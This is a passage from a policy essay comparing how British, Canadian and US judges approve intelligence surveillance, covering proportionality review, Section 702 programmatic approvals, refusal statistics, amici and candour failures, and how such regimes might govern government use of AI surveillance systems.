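The ministry would first have to show that this was necessary on one of the permitted grounds. These include preventing serious crime, but not the organizing of a lawful protest. The Act's definition of serious crime includes some offences that a large number of people commit for a common purpose, so a planned illegal blockade might qualify even without violence. The ministry can rely on the informant's report here.

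The tasking probably passes a bare reasonableness test. The three might have accomplices the informant did not know about, and a minister who wants to check everyone is perhaps too cautious, but not absurd. A judge who thought the search was a mistake would still have to approve it.

Searching the organizers' records would probably fail the proportionality test. Preventing an attack is an important aim, and the search has some connection to it. But the ministry could search the three men's messages first and follow any leads, which would spare dozens of people whom nobody suspects of violence. *Proportionality of interference with qualified rights*, from 39 Essex Chambers, explains that a reasonable policy aim is not enough, and that the court must judge for itself whether the restriction is justified, while leaving the authorities some discretion.

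Suppose the ministry comes back with a narrower request. The system will search only the three men's messages and travel records from the past month, and report other people only if they discussed violence with the three men. A commissioner applying proportionality would probably approve this. The ministry considers its informant reliable and the threat serious, and a judge would normally give weight to that assessment.

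Under full merits review, the judge could still refuse even the narrow request. The judge would decide afresh how far to trust the informant, and might think the remarks were drunken boasting and that extra police on the route could deal with any risk. A bare reasonableness test would allow both requests, a proportionality test would allow only the narrow one, and full merits review might allow neither.

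For the broad request, then, the important change is from reasonableness review to proportionality review. Going further, to merits review, matters when the dispute is about how serious the threat is. In practice, proportionality and merits review are hard to separate, since a judge cannot weigh an intrusion against a threat without forming some view of the threat.

AI would make it harder to judge whether a less intrusive measure would work. An engineer might know that the system could search messages without showing them to an official, or hide every name until it found a threat. A judge who does not know about these options cannot ask why the ministry did not use them. IPCO has a panel of technical advisers, and anyone approving AI taskings would need similar help to apply the test properly.

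### Canada's published reasons

Canada set up a different system in 2019, when it created an Intelligence Commissioner, who must be a retired superior court judge. The commissioner reviews ministerial authorizations for the country's signals intelligence agency and certain decisions about datasets held by its security service. Under Canadian law, the commissioner must decide whether the minister's conclusions are "reasonable", which sounds like the weaker of the British readings.

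The test is stricter than it sounds, because Canadian judges assess the quality of the minister's reasons as well as the outcome. A minister's conclusions can fail if the explanation does not follow from the facts in the file, even if another minister could have justified the same decision. The Canadian commissioner has approved some authorizations only in part, rejecting activities the minister had not adequately justified. British commissioners also refuse a few warrants.

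Canada's commissioner also publishes written decisions, with secret passages removed, so outsiders can judge how demanding the review is. IPCO said in 2018 that it would consider making decisions public, but the public mostly sees annual totals and general descriptions of its work. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether British commissioners apply the strict test they promised in their notice. If an approver of AI taskings used the same wording as section 23, the public would probably learn more about the real standard from published reasons than from the statute.

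The two systems are not direct substitutes, however, because the Canadian commissioner mostly reviews broad authorizations for classes of activity, and the security service must still go to the Federal Court for warrants against individuals. A broad programme is easier to explain in public than the surveillance of one suspect, because almost any detail might alert the suspect.

### How much should the judge defer?

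Singh and Holgate give two reasons for respecting a minister's view of proportionality. Ministers and agencies have far more experience of security threats than a court can have. Ministers also have democratic legitimacy because they are accountable to Parliament.

The argument from experience is strongest on questions such as whether an informant is reliable or what a hostile state intends, because a judge who sees one file has no good way to check the answer. The argument is weaker on how badly a search would intrude on people's lives, which judges assess all the time. Judicial Commissioners also know more than an ordinary court would, because they review warrants regularly and receive quarterly briefings on threats and new technology.

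An agency's expertise is also less certain when it uses AI. It may have watched human informants for decades but used a particular model for only a few months. Its officials may know less about the model's errors than the company that built it, and the minister may know nothing about them. A judge should still listen to the agency about the threat, but has less reason to accept its assurance that the system will find the right people.

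Elected ministers answer to Parliament, which is a good reason to let them decide which threats deserve priority. But that accountability is a poor reason for the judge to defer in the protest case, because the targets are the minister's political opponents. The minister benefits if the protest fails, and the people on the list can't complain to their MPs if they never learn they were on it.

JUSTICE's argument for merits review also starts from secrecy. In an ordinary judicial review, the affected person's lawyers challenge the government's evidence, so a judge who defers on some points still hears what is wrong with the case. A commissioner usually hears only from the government. Asking the commissioner to decide afresh would partly make up for this, though the commissioner would still be relying on a file the agency wrote.

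But supporters of merits review tend to overlook that a judge who decides afresh whether an operation should go ahead shares responsibility for that decision. The minister could blame the judge for refusing an operation if an attack followed, or say that the judge had chosen the operation if it led to abuse. This is close to Forsyth's worry about politics. Lighter review leaves the choice clearly with the minister, even after the judge has approved it.

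The British approach after 2018 is a sensible middle position for most AI taskings. The judge decides whether the intrusion is proportionate and gives weight to the agency's assessment of the threat. Parliament would do better to put this in the statute, since the current notice does not bind the judges. A stricter rule makes sense for taskings aimed at protesters, journalists or opposition politicians. In those cases the approver should decide afresh whether the government has enough evidence of a threat, because the minister has a personal interest in finding a threat.

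## Does the US surveillance court approve single targets or whole programmes?

The FISA court does both. When the FBI wants to read the email of a suspected spy in Washington, it must convince a judge that this particular person probably works for a foreign power. Under Section 702, the court approves only the yearly rules, and the agencies choose the targets.

When Congress created the court in 1978, the court approved only single targets. Earlier that decade, a Senate committee had shown that the FBI and other agencies spied for years on Americans, including Martin Luther King Jr., without asking a judge. Presidents had claimed that national security allowed this. The new law required the government to get a court order first, but Congress wrote it to exclude foreigners overseas, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2023). By 2008, many terrorists and other targets abroad were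 using American internet companies. Congress responded with Section 702, which put the collection of their messages under the court's supervision without requiring an order for each person.

### An order against one person

Suppose the FBI believes that a political consultant in Washington secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. Agents and Justice Department lawyers prepare an application, which the attorney general must approve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe her and state under oath the facts that point to foreign control. It must also say what information the FBI wants and for how long, and propose minimization rules for information collected about other Americans. A senior national security official, such as the FBI director, must certify that the government is seeking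 foreign intelligence and cannot reasonably get it through ordinary investigation.

The judge hears only the government's side. To approve the surveillance, the judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds based on evidence, to believe that the consultant is an agent of a foreign power and that she uses the email account or is about to. If the judge finds this and the application meets the statute's other requirements, then under the text on govinfo the judge "shall" issue the order, as requested or with changes, and cannot refuse just because the surveillance seems unwise.

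The judge checks the official's certification much less strictly. Because the consultant is an American, the judge must find it "not clearly erroneous", a test FindLaw reproduces from the same section. A judge who suspected that agents could learn as much by interviewing the consultant's clients would still have to accept the certification unless the file showed it was plainly wrong. If the consultant were a foreign diplomat, the judge would check only that the certification had been included.

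A British commissioner would ask whether reading a target's email was proportionate to the threat, but the American statute has no such step. The American judge therefore has real control over who can become a target but little say over whether the surveillance is worth the intrusion.

An American cannot count as a foreign agent solely because of speech, protest or other activity the First Amendment protects. Much depends on the word "solely", here and in the 2024 ban on using AI to track protesters, because it limits the protection to cases where there are no other grounds.

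The court considers the account or place to be monitored as well as the person. In January 2025 it refused an FBI application involving a classified technique, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place it wanted to monitor.

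An order against an American lasts at most 90 days. To continue, the FBI must apply again, generally to the same judge. It must also summarize the foreign intelligence it has obtained so far, so the judge will learn if three months of reading the consultant's email have produced nothing.

### One approval for hundreds of thousands of targets

Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sign certifications, each describing a category of foreign intelligence that the agencies may collect for up to a year. The court has approved four categories: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. Three sets of rules come with the certifications.

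Under the targeting procedures, an analyst must reasonably believe that a target is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have, receive or communicate intelligence in an approved category. The analyst must also write down the facts behind that belief. The target need not be a spy or a terrorist, so a business executive who often talks to foreign ministers might qualify.

The minimization procedures limit how the agencies keep, use and share what they collect. In reports, for example, the agencies generally replace an American's name with "a U.S. person" unless readers need the name to understand the intelligence. The querying procedures require searches of the stored messages to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and FBI staff need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search for an American.

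The court decides whether this package meets the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It also reads reports of past violations and can limit or end the programme if the agencies break the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* notes that the court doesn't decide whether there is probable cause against any individual target.

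Reviewing rules can still change what agencies do. In February 2025 the court refused the first version of the drug certification because the procedures of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved the new version in April. The ruling changed how both agencies would handle every message they collected under that certification, which an order about a single suspect could not do.

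But the judge does not see individual targets before collection starts. In 2025, the court issued two approvals covering what ODNI estimates were 349,823 targets. It also issued 278 orders against individual targets that year, covering about 606 people and groups. Justice Department lawyers review every target the NSA chooses, and the court receives reports of the errors they find. This is a serious check on mistakes, but the lawyers work for the executive branch and review each target only after the NSA has chosen it.

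### Britain's bulk and thematic warrants

A British bulk interception warrant also approves a whole programme, but differs from Section 702 mainly in when analysts make their choices. Under Section 702, an agency picks a foreigner's phone number or email address before collecting the messages. With a bulk warrant, a British agency can collect a large volume of messages and choose from them later.

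Britain's "thematic" warrants, which target groups with a common purpose, fall between the two American forms. For interception, a minister or senior official can usually add a person later and need only notify a commissioner. Adding a new purpose to a bulk interception warrant normally requires a commissioner's approval.

| Form of approval | What the judge approves | What officials can choose alone |
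|---|---|---|
| Traditional FISA order | A target and the accounts or places to monitor | How to carry out the surveillance |
| British thematic warrant | An investigation and the group it concerns | Often, names they add later |
| Section 702 certification | Categories of intelligence and three sets of rules | Every foreign target |
| British bulk interception warrant | Large-scale collection and the purposes for examining it | What to examine, with extra protection for people in Britain |

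If an AI statute used the British rules for thematic interception, a judge could approve a search for "everyone organizing the blockade" and never rule on most of the names the system found.

### The approval that outlived its law

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, so that lawmakers must regularly decide whether to keep it. In April 2026, Republican defections in the House defeated renewals of five years and 18 months, and Congress instead passed two short extensions, the second for 45 days, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The House also passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms, but attached it to a ban on a central bank digital currency. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against taking it up.

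By then President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who usually supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice, and it expired on 12 June.

The surveillance continued despite the lapse. Under the 2008 law, any existing order "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so that approval, which remains secret, lasts until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Companies that refuse to hand over messages risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had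 not substantially reduced collection.

The March approval covers rules instead of a fixed list of names, and the continuation clause does not limit the agencies to the people they were already watching in June. So it appears the agencies can keep adding targets under a statute that Congress let expire.

The fight over renewal continued into early December. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Clayton and the CIA director had asked Congress to act before Democrats take control in January, because the new majority would probably demand stricter warrant rules. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) says that as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill. They had still not finished that bill in the first days of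 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

If Congress does nothing before the approval runs out, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, and many current targets probably would not meet the probable-cause test. Six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would replace the court's approval with the president's.

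A continuation clause makes sense because an agency following a terrorist cell should not have to stop when Congress fails to renew the law in time. But nine months is far longer than an orderly shutdown needs, and it made the expiry date less effective at forcing a decision. The government lost little in June, so it had little reason to accept reforms. A government that expected Congress to refuse a renewal could also gain even more time by asking the court for its yearly approval early.

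The delay would be riskier with AI, because developers release new models every few months. Late in a one-year approval, the agency might be running a system that the judge never examined. A statute on AI approvals could instead end every programmatic approval within 60 days of the statute's own expiry and forbid new targets during that time. Case-by-case orders could run their full term, since they cover few people and expire soon.

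### Two approvals for one protest

The interior ministry's informant implicated three of the 40 or so organizers. A case-by-case order might read:

> The ministry may use its AI system, in the version described in the application, to search the messages and travel records of A, B and C from the past month for plans of violence at Saturday's protest. The system may name another person only if that person discussed violence with A, B or C. It may not search that person's own records. To do so, the ministry must apply for a new order. This order expires on Sunday at midnight.

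A programmatic approval, modelled on Section 702, might read:

> For one year, the ministry may use its AI system to look for plans of serious violence at large public gatherings. An officer may select a person for a search only after recording specific facts that suggest the person is linked to such plans. Organizing, funding or attending a lawful protest does not count as such a fact. The system may search messages and travel records, but not tax records. The ministry must send the court monthly figures and report every breach of these rules.

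The order and the programmatic approval would both forbid the original list of organizers, but the order is much harder to get around. Under the order, the ministry must return to the judge before it can search the other 37 organizers' records. Under the programmatic approval, an officer could record that each of them "is in frequent contact with a suspect". That would be true, because people who organize a protest together talk to each other, and the officer might honestly think it was enough to justify a search. The court would see only that the monthly total had risen by 37.

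Programmatic approval can reveal patterns that are hard to see in individual orders. Suppose the ministry investigates 30 protests in a year, and 28 of them oppose the government. Each application might look reasonable to the judge who receives it. A court that demanded figures for the whole year, broken down by the cause of each protest, could see the bias and ask about it. The figures could also show how often the system had confused two people with the same name.

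The case for programmatic approval is mostly about workload. The FISA court has 11 judges. If each order covered two people, individual orders for all of the 2025 targets under Section 702 would require each judge to decide more than 60 applications every working day. Agents would have to gather evidence for each one, and lawyers would have to write it up. Judges could not give that many files serious attention. The ministry's order, by contrast, concerns three people and one weekend, and a judge could read the whole file in an hour or two.

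### How each approval can drift

An order approved for a specific case can expand as accounts are added to it. The FISA court sometimes amends an order to add an account that the target has started using, and ODNI leaves such amendments out of its count of orders. That makes sense when a suspect gets a new phone, but an AI system could find dozens of "related" accounts in a minute. If the ministry treated them all as routine additions, an order against three people would become an investigation of their friends. The order should therefore specify who can approve additions and how many are allowed.

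Surveillance under a programmatic approval can grow without any change to the approval's text. The estimated number of Section 702 targets rose by 30 percent between 2023 and 2025, and the government did not need the court's permission. Congress and the court approved other expansions, and the need for outside approval at least gave somebody a chance to object. In 2024 Congress added the drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified that the same law let the government demand help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organizations.

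An AI programme can also drift through technical changes. Suppose the ministry's system scores people for possible links to violence and flags everyone above 90 out of 100 for an officer to consider. If an engineer lowers the cutoff to 80, the system might flag five times as many people, although the judge's rules have not changed. A software update could accidentally have the same effect. A programmatic approval for AI should fix the scoring threshold, cap how many people officers can select, and require the ministry to return to the court before it changes the model or adds a source of data.

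### Which AI tasks suit which approval

Case-by-case authorization suits tasks where one wrong decision does serious harm and there are few enough decisions for a judge to examine each one. Examples include searching the private records of a protest organizer, following someone through a city with facial recognition, and using an AI agent to break into a particular company's network. In each case the agency can tell the judge whom it is targeting and why.

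Approving a whole programme is better when the work involves many decisions with smaller individual consequences, especially if testing can reveal the errors. Translating intercepted foreign messages, flagging malicious software on government networks and choosing which tax returns a human auditor should check all fit. A judge gains little from looking at one flagged tax return, and more from knowing whether the system flags poor people's returns more often than other returns with the same irregularities.

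Many dangerous tasks begin as broad programmes and later target individuals. For example, a system reads thousands of public posts to estimate the size of a crowd, and then an official asks who is behind the event. The best arrangement would be programmatic approval for the routine work and an individual order when the government wants to single out a person.

Reformers want something similar for Section 702. The agencies could collect foreigners' messages under yearly approvals but would need a warrant or other court order to search those messages for an American's private communications. More than two dozen groups demanded this in November, and Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes their warning that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyze Americans' data at scale. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that requiring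 a separate warrant for information the government has already collected would be a mistake in terrorism and espionage cases.

Baker's objection has some force in emergencies, and any such rule would have to allow for them. But reviewing searches would be much more manageable than reviewing collection. In 2025 the agencies reported about 15,000 search terms associated with Americans. If each had required an order, every FISA judge would have had five or six a day. That is too many for part-time work, but a larger court could handle them. The count includes only searches the agencies recognize and log, and a still-secret 2026 ruling reportedly criticized them for using filter tools to run searches for Americans without logging them as such.

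An AI statute would face the same difficulty defining when the government has singled someone out. If the ministry needed an order only when an official typed in a name, it could have the system rank everyone who posted about the protest and then read the top 40 entries without one. The statute should require the individual order before the system reveals any person's identity to an official, whether or not the official asked for that person by name.

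## Are these approvers rubber stamps?

Critics have called the FISA court a rubber stamp for years, and for its first decades the public had little evidence to the contrary. In 1978, Congress created both the court and a Court of Review to hear the government's appeals against refusals. Chin notes in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2021) that the Court of Review first met in 2002, because the government had not appealed a ruling in 24 years. Perhaps the judges almost never refused anything the government cared about, or perhaps government lawyers fixed or dropped their weak applications before a judge could refuse them.

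### One year, counted twice

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counts final applications, meaning those the government signs and formally files. In 2025, the government filed 254 for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. The court approved all 250 that included a request for electronic surveillance, and changed the proposed order in only eight of them.

The judiciary's own figures look very different because they count what happened to draft applications. Since 2015 the law has required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish these figures each year, in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The government must normally send the court a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. If a judge has doubts, government lawyers can abandon the draft or rewrite it, and the final version then goes through easily.

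| Outcome | What it means | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | The court made no substantive change to the proposed order | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | The court changed the order, for example by shortening it | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | The court approved some targets, places or methods but not others | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | The court refused, or the government gave up after learning that it would | 0 | 3 |

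The table covers applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches. The judiciary's overall total for 2024 was higher, at 352, because it included other requests, such as those for business records. One surveillance application was pending at the end of that year.

On this count, the court changed or refused at least part of 26 percent of the applications it decided in 2024 and 39 percent of those in 2025. Two years are too few to establish a trend, but the figures do show that the judges don't simply sign whatever they receive. The Justice Department's nearly perfect record comes mostly from its lawyers learning what the court will accept.

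The judiciary's figures have weaknesses too. An order counts as "modified" whether the judge adds a minor reporting requirement or rewrites the rules protecting other people's messages. The 15 partial denials in each year are better evidence, because in those cases the court withheld something the government had asked for. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also leaves out cases in which a judge's questions led the government to add facts to its application but the proposed order stayed the same, so the count omits some of the court's influence.

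### Thirteen refusals in Britain

British commissioners refuse far less, at least on paper. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the main powers:

| Request | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted hacking | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 |
| Keeping confidential lawyer-client material | 144 | 3 |
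| Bulk personal datasets, by class | 90 | 1 |
| Bulk hacking | 29 | 0 |
| Bulk interception | 27 | 0 |

Including the smaller categories, commissioners refused 13 of roughly 7,200 requests, or about 0.2 percent. They also asked for clarification in 93 cases, most of which they approved after the agency supplied enough information or revised its request.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the American ones. When the US government drops a draft application because the court would refuse it, the judiciary counts that as a denial. For every power in IPCO's table above, approvals and refusals add up to the number of requests considered, so either no agency withdrew a request that year or the table leaves withdrawals out. Agencies did withdraw some in earlier years, and IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes withdrawals after a commissioner's question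 as an example of the value of judicial oversight.

Agencies also brief IPCO on some requests before submitting them. IPCO encourages them to do this well in advance for new or contentious applications, and its staff or commissioners can give a non-binding opinion. If an agency learns at this stage that its plan is too broad, it can narrow the plan before applying, and the change won't appear in any statistic.

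The best British evidence that the approvers are not rubber stamps comes from 2019, when commissioners refused "a number of" thematic warrants, which cover groups, for hacking by law enforcement agencies. Some applications described people in general terms without making clear why the police could not reasonably name them. Others did not adequately explain why hacking everyone who fitted the description was necessary and proportionate.

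IPCO played these refusals down. It said that they generally did not result from misuse of the powers or suggest that the operations were unnecessary, and that the commissioners wanted the legal documents to be correct and consistent. But the documents in a thematic warrant determine whose phones the police may hack, so a commissioner who insists on names is protecting people.

The problem continued after the refusals. IPCO's inspectors and lawyers took the commissioners' concerns to the police forces, but in 2023 agencies and police were still interpreting the Act's categories differently, so the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversaw a review of thematic warrants.

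### One side, in secret, again and again

Critics point to one-sided hearings as well as approval rates. At the Court of Review's first hearing, twelve senior government lawyers came to argue for the surveillance, and nobody was there to argue against it. One of the three judges, Ralph Guy, said that someone reading the transcript might think the FISA court was the adversary.

Judges also approve ordinary search warrants after hearing only from the government, but a criminal defendant may later be able to challenge the search. Targets of foreign-intelligence surveillance generally never get that chance. Chin points out that four judges in turn approved surveillance of the former Trump adviser Carter Page on applications with serious errors, and that those errors would probably have stayed secret without the political uproar around the case.

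Secrecy also skews the approver's incentives. If a judge refuses a warrant and an attack follows, officials will know who refused it, but the target of an unjustified warrant probably won't find out about it. A judge who wanted to avoid blame would therefore approve doubtful requests.

Approvers may also become too familiar with the agencies they review, because the same few agencies appear before the same small group of judges year after year. In Britain, agencies and police also brief the commissioners on current threats, so the commissioners' view of those threats comes partly from the people seeking their approval. Discussing a difficult request early may improve it, but a commissioner may find it harder to refuse an application that their office helped shape.

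Familiarity has not made either body uncritical. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a guide by a group that wants much stronger reforms, lists several cases in which the FISA court rejected government positions. In 2011 the court ruled that one form of NSA internet collection violated the Fourth Amendment, partly because the agency's rules did not adequately protect the more than 50,000 purely domestic communications it collected each year. In 2022 the court ruled that the government could not use Section 702 to demand help from a particular service provider, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023.

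IPCO also criticizes the agencies in public. Its report for 2025 disclosed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could not account for thousands of data storage devices. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that IPCO was "very concerned" and disappointed by how long GCHQ had taken to investigate. This is good evidence of independence, but publishing criticism afterwards is easier than stopping an operation that an agency calls urgent.

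The American rulings also show more about how the court reviews programmes than about how it reviews applications to monitor individuals. A judge deciding whether the FBI may read one person's email relies mostly on the FBI's account of that person, and doesn't have the violation reports that the court sees when it reviews a programme. A court could therefore be demanding about programmes and still miss weak evidence in individual applications.

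### The same refusal rate from good and bad judges

IPCO says in its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) that the low number of refusals indicates both careful preparation by the agencies and a rigorous approach by the commissioners. Careful preparation is plausible, but the numbers don't show that the commissioners were rigorous, because a commissioner who barely read the files would also refuse very few.

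Suppose, for example, that an agency's staff draft 1,000 applications in a year, and 100 are defective because the evidence is too thin or the search too broad. The agency's lawyers drop some of the defective drafts, and the judge then refuses some of the defective ones that remain. For simplicity, assume that the lawyers and the judge never reject a sound application.

| | Defective applications the lawyers remove | Applications the judge sees | Applications the judge refuses | Refusal rate | Defective applications approved |
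|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lawyers, good judge | 90 | 910 | 5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Careless lawyers, poor judge | 50 | 950 | 5 | 0.5% | 45 |
| Careless lawyers, good judge | 50 | 950 | 25 | 2.6% | 25 |

The refusal rates in the first two rows are almost identical, but the good judge catches half of the defective applications that arrive, while the poor judge catches only one in ten. As a result, the second system approves nine times as many defective applications as the first.

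A higher refusal rate is not necessarily good news either. In the third row, the judge is as skilled as the one in the first row and refuses five times as many applications, but 25 bad requests still get through because the agency sends so many. If Parliament told commissioners to refuse at least 2 percent of warrants, agencies could meet the target by checking their drafts less carefully.

The quality of the lawyers' checks also depends on the judge. Lawyers who expect a judge to find a weak argument have a reason to remove it first, but they may stop trying if they learn that the judge approves everything. A judge known to be strict can therefore have a very low refusal rate. Such a judge deserves some of the credit for the agency's careful drafts, but outsiders cannot tell from the refusal rate how much.

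The American count of drafts helps because it includes some of the changes made before a final decision. But it doesn't settle whether the court is a rubber stamp, since the court might modify 82 orders and still miss a false statement in the 83rd.

### How to test an approver

Measuring how many bad applications an approver misses requires an independent way to identify them. One method is blind re-review. An inspector takes a random sample of decided applications, removes the first judge's decisions and gives the files to a second judge. If the second judge would have refused many requests that the first approved, a small panel can examine the disagreements. The sample should include some refusals, so that the second judge can't assume every file was approved.

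Blind re-review would show whether decisions depend on which judge receives the file, but it would miss mistakes that both judges make because they share the same habits. For example, both might always accept an agency's assurance that no less intrusive method would work. A second judge also cannot discover that an agent left an important fact out of the file.

Seeded applications partly solve this problem. An inspector writes fictional requests with known defects and mixes them with the real ones, much as security testers try to carry fake weapons through an airport. For an AI system, the inspector might request a search of the records of 40 protest organizers but give evidence against only three. The application would refer throughout to "the group's violent intentions", and a careful judge should notice that nothing connects the other 37 to violence.

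A fairly small number of tests would reveal a lot. If the inspector inserted 20 seeded applications over a year, a judge who catches half of all defects would catch about ten on average. Such a judge would have only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching two or fewer, so a score of two would be a serious warning.

Someone must stop an approved test application before it reaches a phone company or an AI system. American applications contain sworn statements, so Congress would probably have to authorize fictional ones explicitly. The tests also have to contain the kinds of mistakes agencies really make, because a mediocre judge will score well if inspectors insert only obvious errors.

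Published reasons would show the public whether an approver engaged with the hardest part of a case or merely repeated the government's argument, which test scores cannot show. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner already publishes reasons, and US law now requires the government to release significant FISA court opinions as far as practicable, though it may publish a summary instead when national security requires it. Readers still can't see what was missing from the file, and an approver can write polished reasons for a decision made in five minutes. Published reasons are therefore most useful when the public can also see how the approver performs in tests.

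The American evidence is good enough to reject the claim that judges approve everything unchanged. The British evidence is weaker, because visible refusals and requests for clarification together affect fewer than 2 percent of cases and most of the discussion before a decision is hidden. The public cannot tell how many unjustified requests are approved in either country, because the yearly statistics from the FISA court and IPCO do not include results from blind re-review or seeded applications.

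### Someone to argue the other side

After Edward Snowden's leaks, Congress tried to make the American hearings less one-sided. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 created a panel of outside experts with security clearances, mostly lawyers, who can serve as amici curiae, or "friends of the court". When a case raises a new or significant question of law, the court must appoint one of them unless it finds that this would be inappropriate. In other cases, the judge decides whether to appoint one.

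Amici have advised on questions such as whether the government could keep old phone records and whether it could use a "highly sensitive technique" under Section 702. One of their cases, which came close to the problem of government AI, concerned the use of partly automated systems to vet immigrants who weren't suspected of anything.

But the court rarely appoints amici. According to EPIC, it did so only 29 times between the 2015 law and the end of 2023, and never for an application to watch an individual. In 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people.

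Chin, then a law student at Yale, interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. He found that amici had not substantially delayed intelligence collection, but that the available record showed that they had only a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties. Interviews were probably his best method, since the proceedings are secret. But the participants may have misjudged their own influence, and Chin could not check their accounts against most of the files.

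Congress changed the law again in 2024, and the court must now normally appoint an amicus when it reviews Section 702 programmes. This should bring more outside scrutiny to the approvals that affect the most people. But the same law limits amici to the issues the court has identified, so an amicus who spots a different problem may have no way to raise it, even though spotting what the judge missed is one of the best reasons to have an outsider there.

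Chin proposed a permanent special advocate to oppose the government in the FISA court. Congress had considered and rejected such an office in 2015. EPIC lists powers in the rejected version that amici lack, including an unconditional right to take part in some cases, full access to the relevant information and the ability to represent Americans under surveillance. Chin added a duty to audit applications after the court had approved them. An auditor who can compare an application with the FBI's case file can find omissions that a second judge would miss.

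He considers the objections that an advocate would slow the court and make the government less willing to help it. The amici's record is somewhat reassuring about delay, but it covers only a few cases, none of them an ordinary application against an individual. The court received 257 surveillance and search applications in 2025, about one per working day. A small office could read all of them and oppose only the doubtful ones.

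A harder problem is that government lawyers, who currently discuss weak points with the court before filing, might say less if an opponent were listening. A duty of candour would limit the damage, but only if someone enforced it.

For AI taskings, the advocate would need engineers as well as lawyers. If the ministry said a less intrusive search was technically impossible, an engineer should be able to test the claim on the system itself.

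A permanent advocate would also get to know the judges and agencies, and might grow reluctant to oppose them. The inspector should therefore send the seeded applications to the advocate as well as the judge, and publish how many each caught.

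## What if the applicant misleads the approver, or an AI writes the application?

A secret warrant application usually has no opponent, so the duty of candour requires the applicant to do some of an opponent's work. British public authorities owe the courts "full, fair and accurate disclosure" of the relevant facts, in the words of Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026).

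An application can mislead a judge even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the interior ministry's informant really did report that three organizers had discussed attacking the police, but the ministry leaves out that he has twice invented stories for money. The judge would not know how weak the evidence was.

Judges' deference to agencies on national security also depends on candour. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025) wrote in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* that agencies deserve this deference only as far as courts can trust how they prepare and present their assessments.

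### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 and 2017, the FBI used four flawed applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump adviser who had done business in Russia. Justice Department lawyers are supposed to question the FBI's facts before an application reaches a judge. Margulies (2021) argues in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA* that the department deferred to the FBI, whose leaders stressed the bureau's reputation for superior information. The department's inspector general, who reviewed the applications in 2019, described a failure of both process and leadership.

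The inspector general found that the FBI had left out facts that weakened its case. For example, it omitted that Page had told another American agency about some of his past contacts with Russian intelligence officers, which makes those contacts look less suspicious. The FBI also repeated allegations in its renewal applications after interviewing a source whose account undercut them. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received probation.

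The government has misdescribed whole programmes too. It did not tell the FISA court about the purely domestic messages when the court first approved the NSA internet collection that it ruled against in 2011. In a separate case about Americans' phone records, the government said its reports had been inaccurate partly because no single person at the NSA had a complete technical understanding of the system. An AI agent that plans its own steps will probably be harder for an agency to describe than a database of phone records.

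Margulies sees a paradox here. The court can push the Justice Department to question the FBI harder, but only if both give the court accurate information.

### MI5's false evidence

In Britain's best-documented failure of candour, MI5 misled courts in lawsuits, not in warrant applications. The case is still relevant to warrants because MI5 also misled IPCO, the body that reviews them.

In 2020 the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was investigating a violent right-wing extremist, now known as Agent X, who was also an MI5 informant. X had used his connection with MI5 to terrorize his partner, "Beth". MI5's policy is neither to confirm nor deny who its informants are, but its head of communications told De Simone that X was one, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a story. The two men spoke nine times, sometimes for 40 minutes or more.

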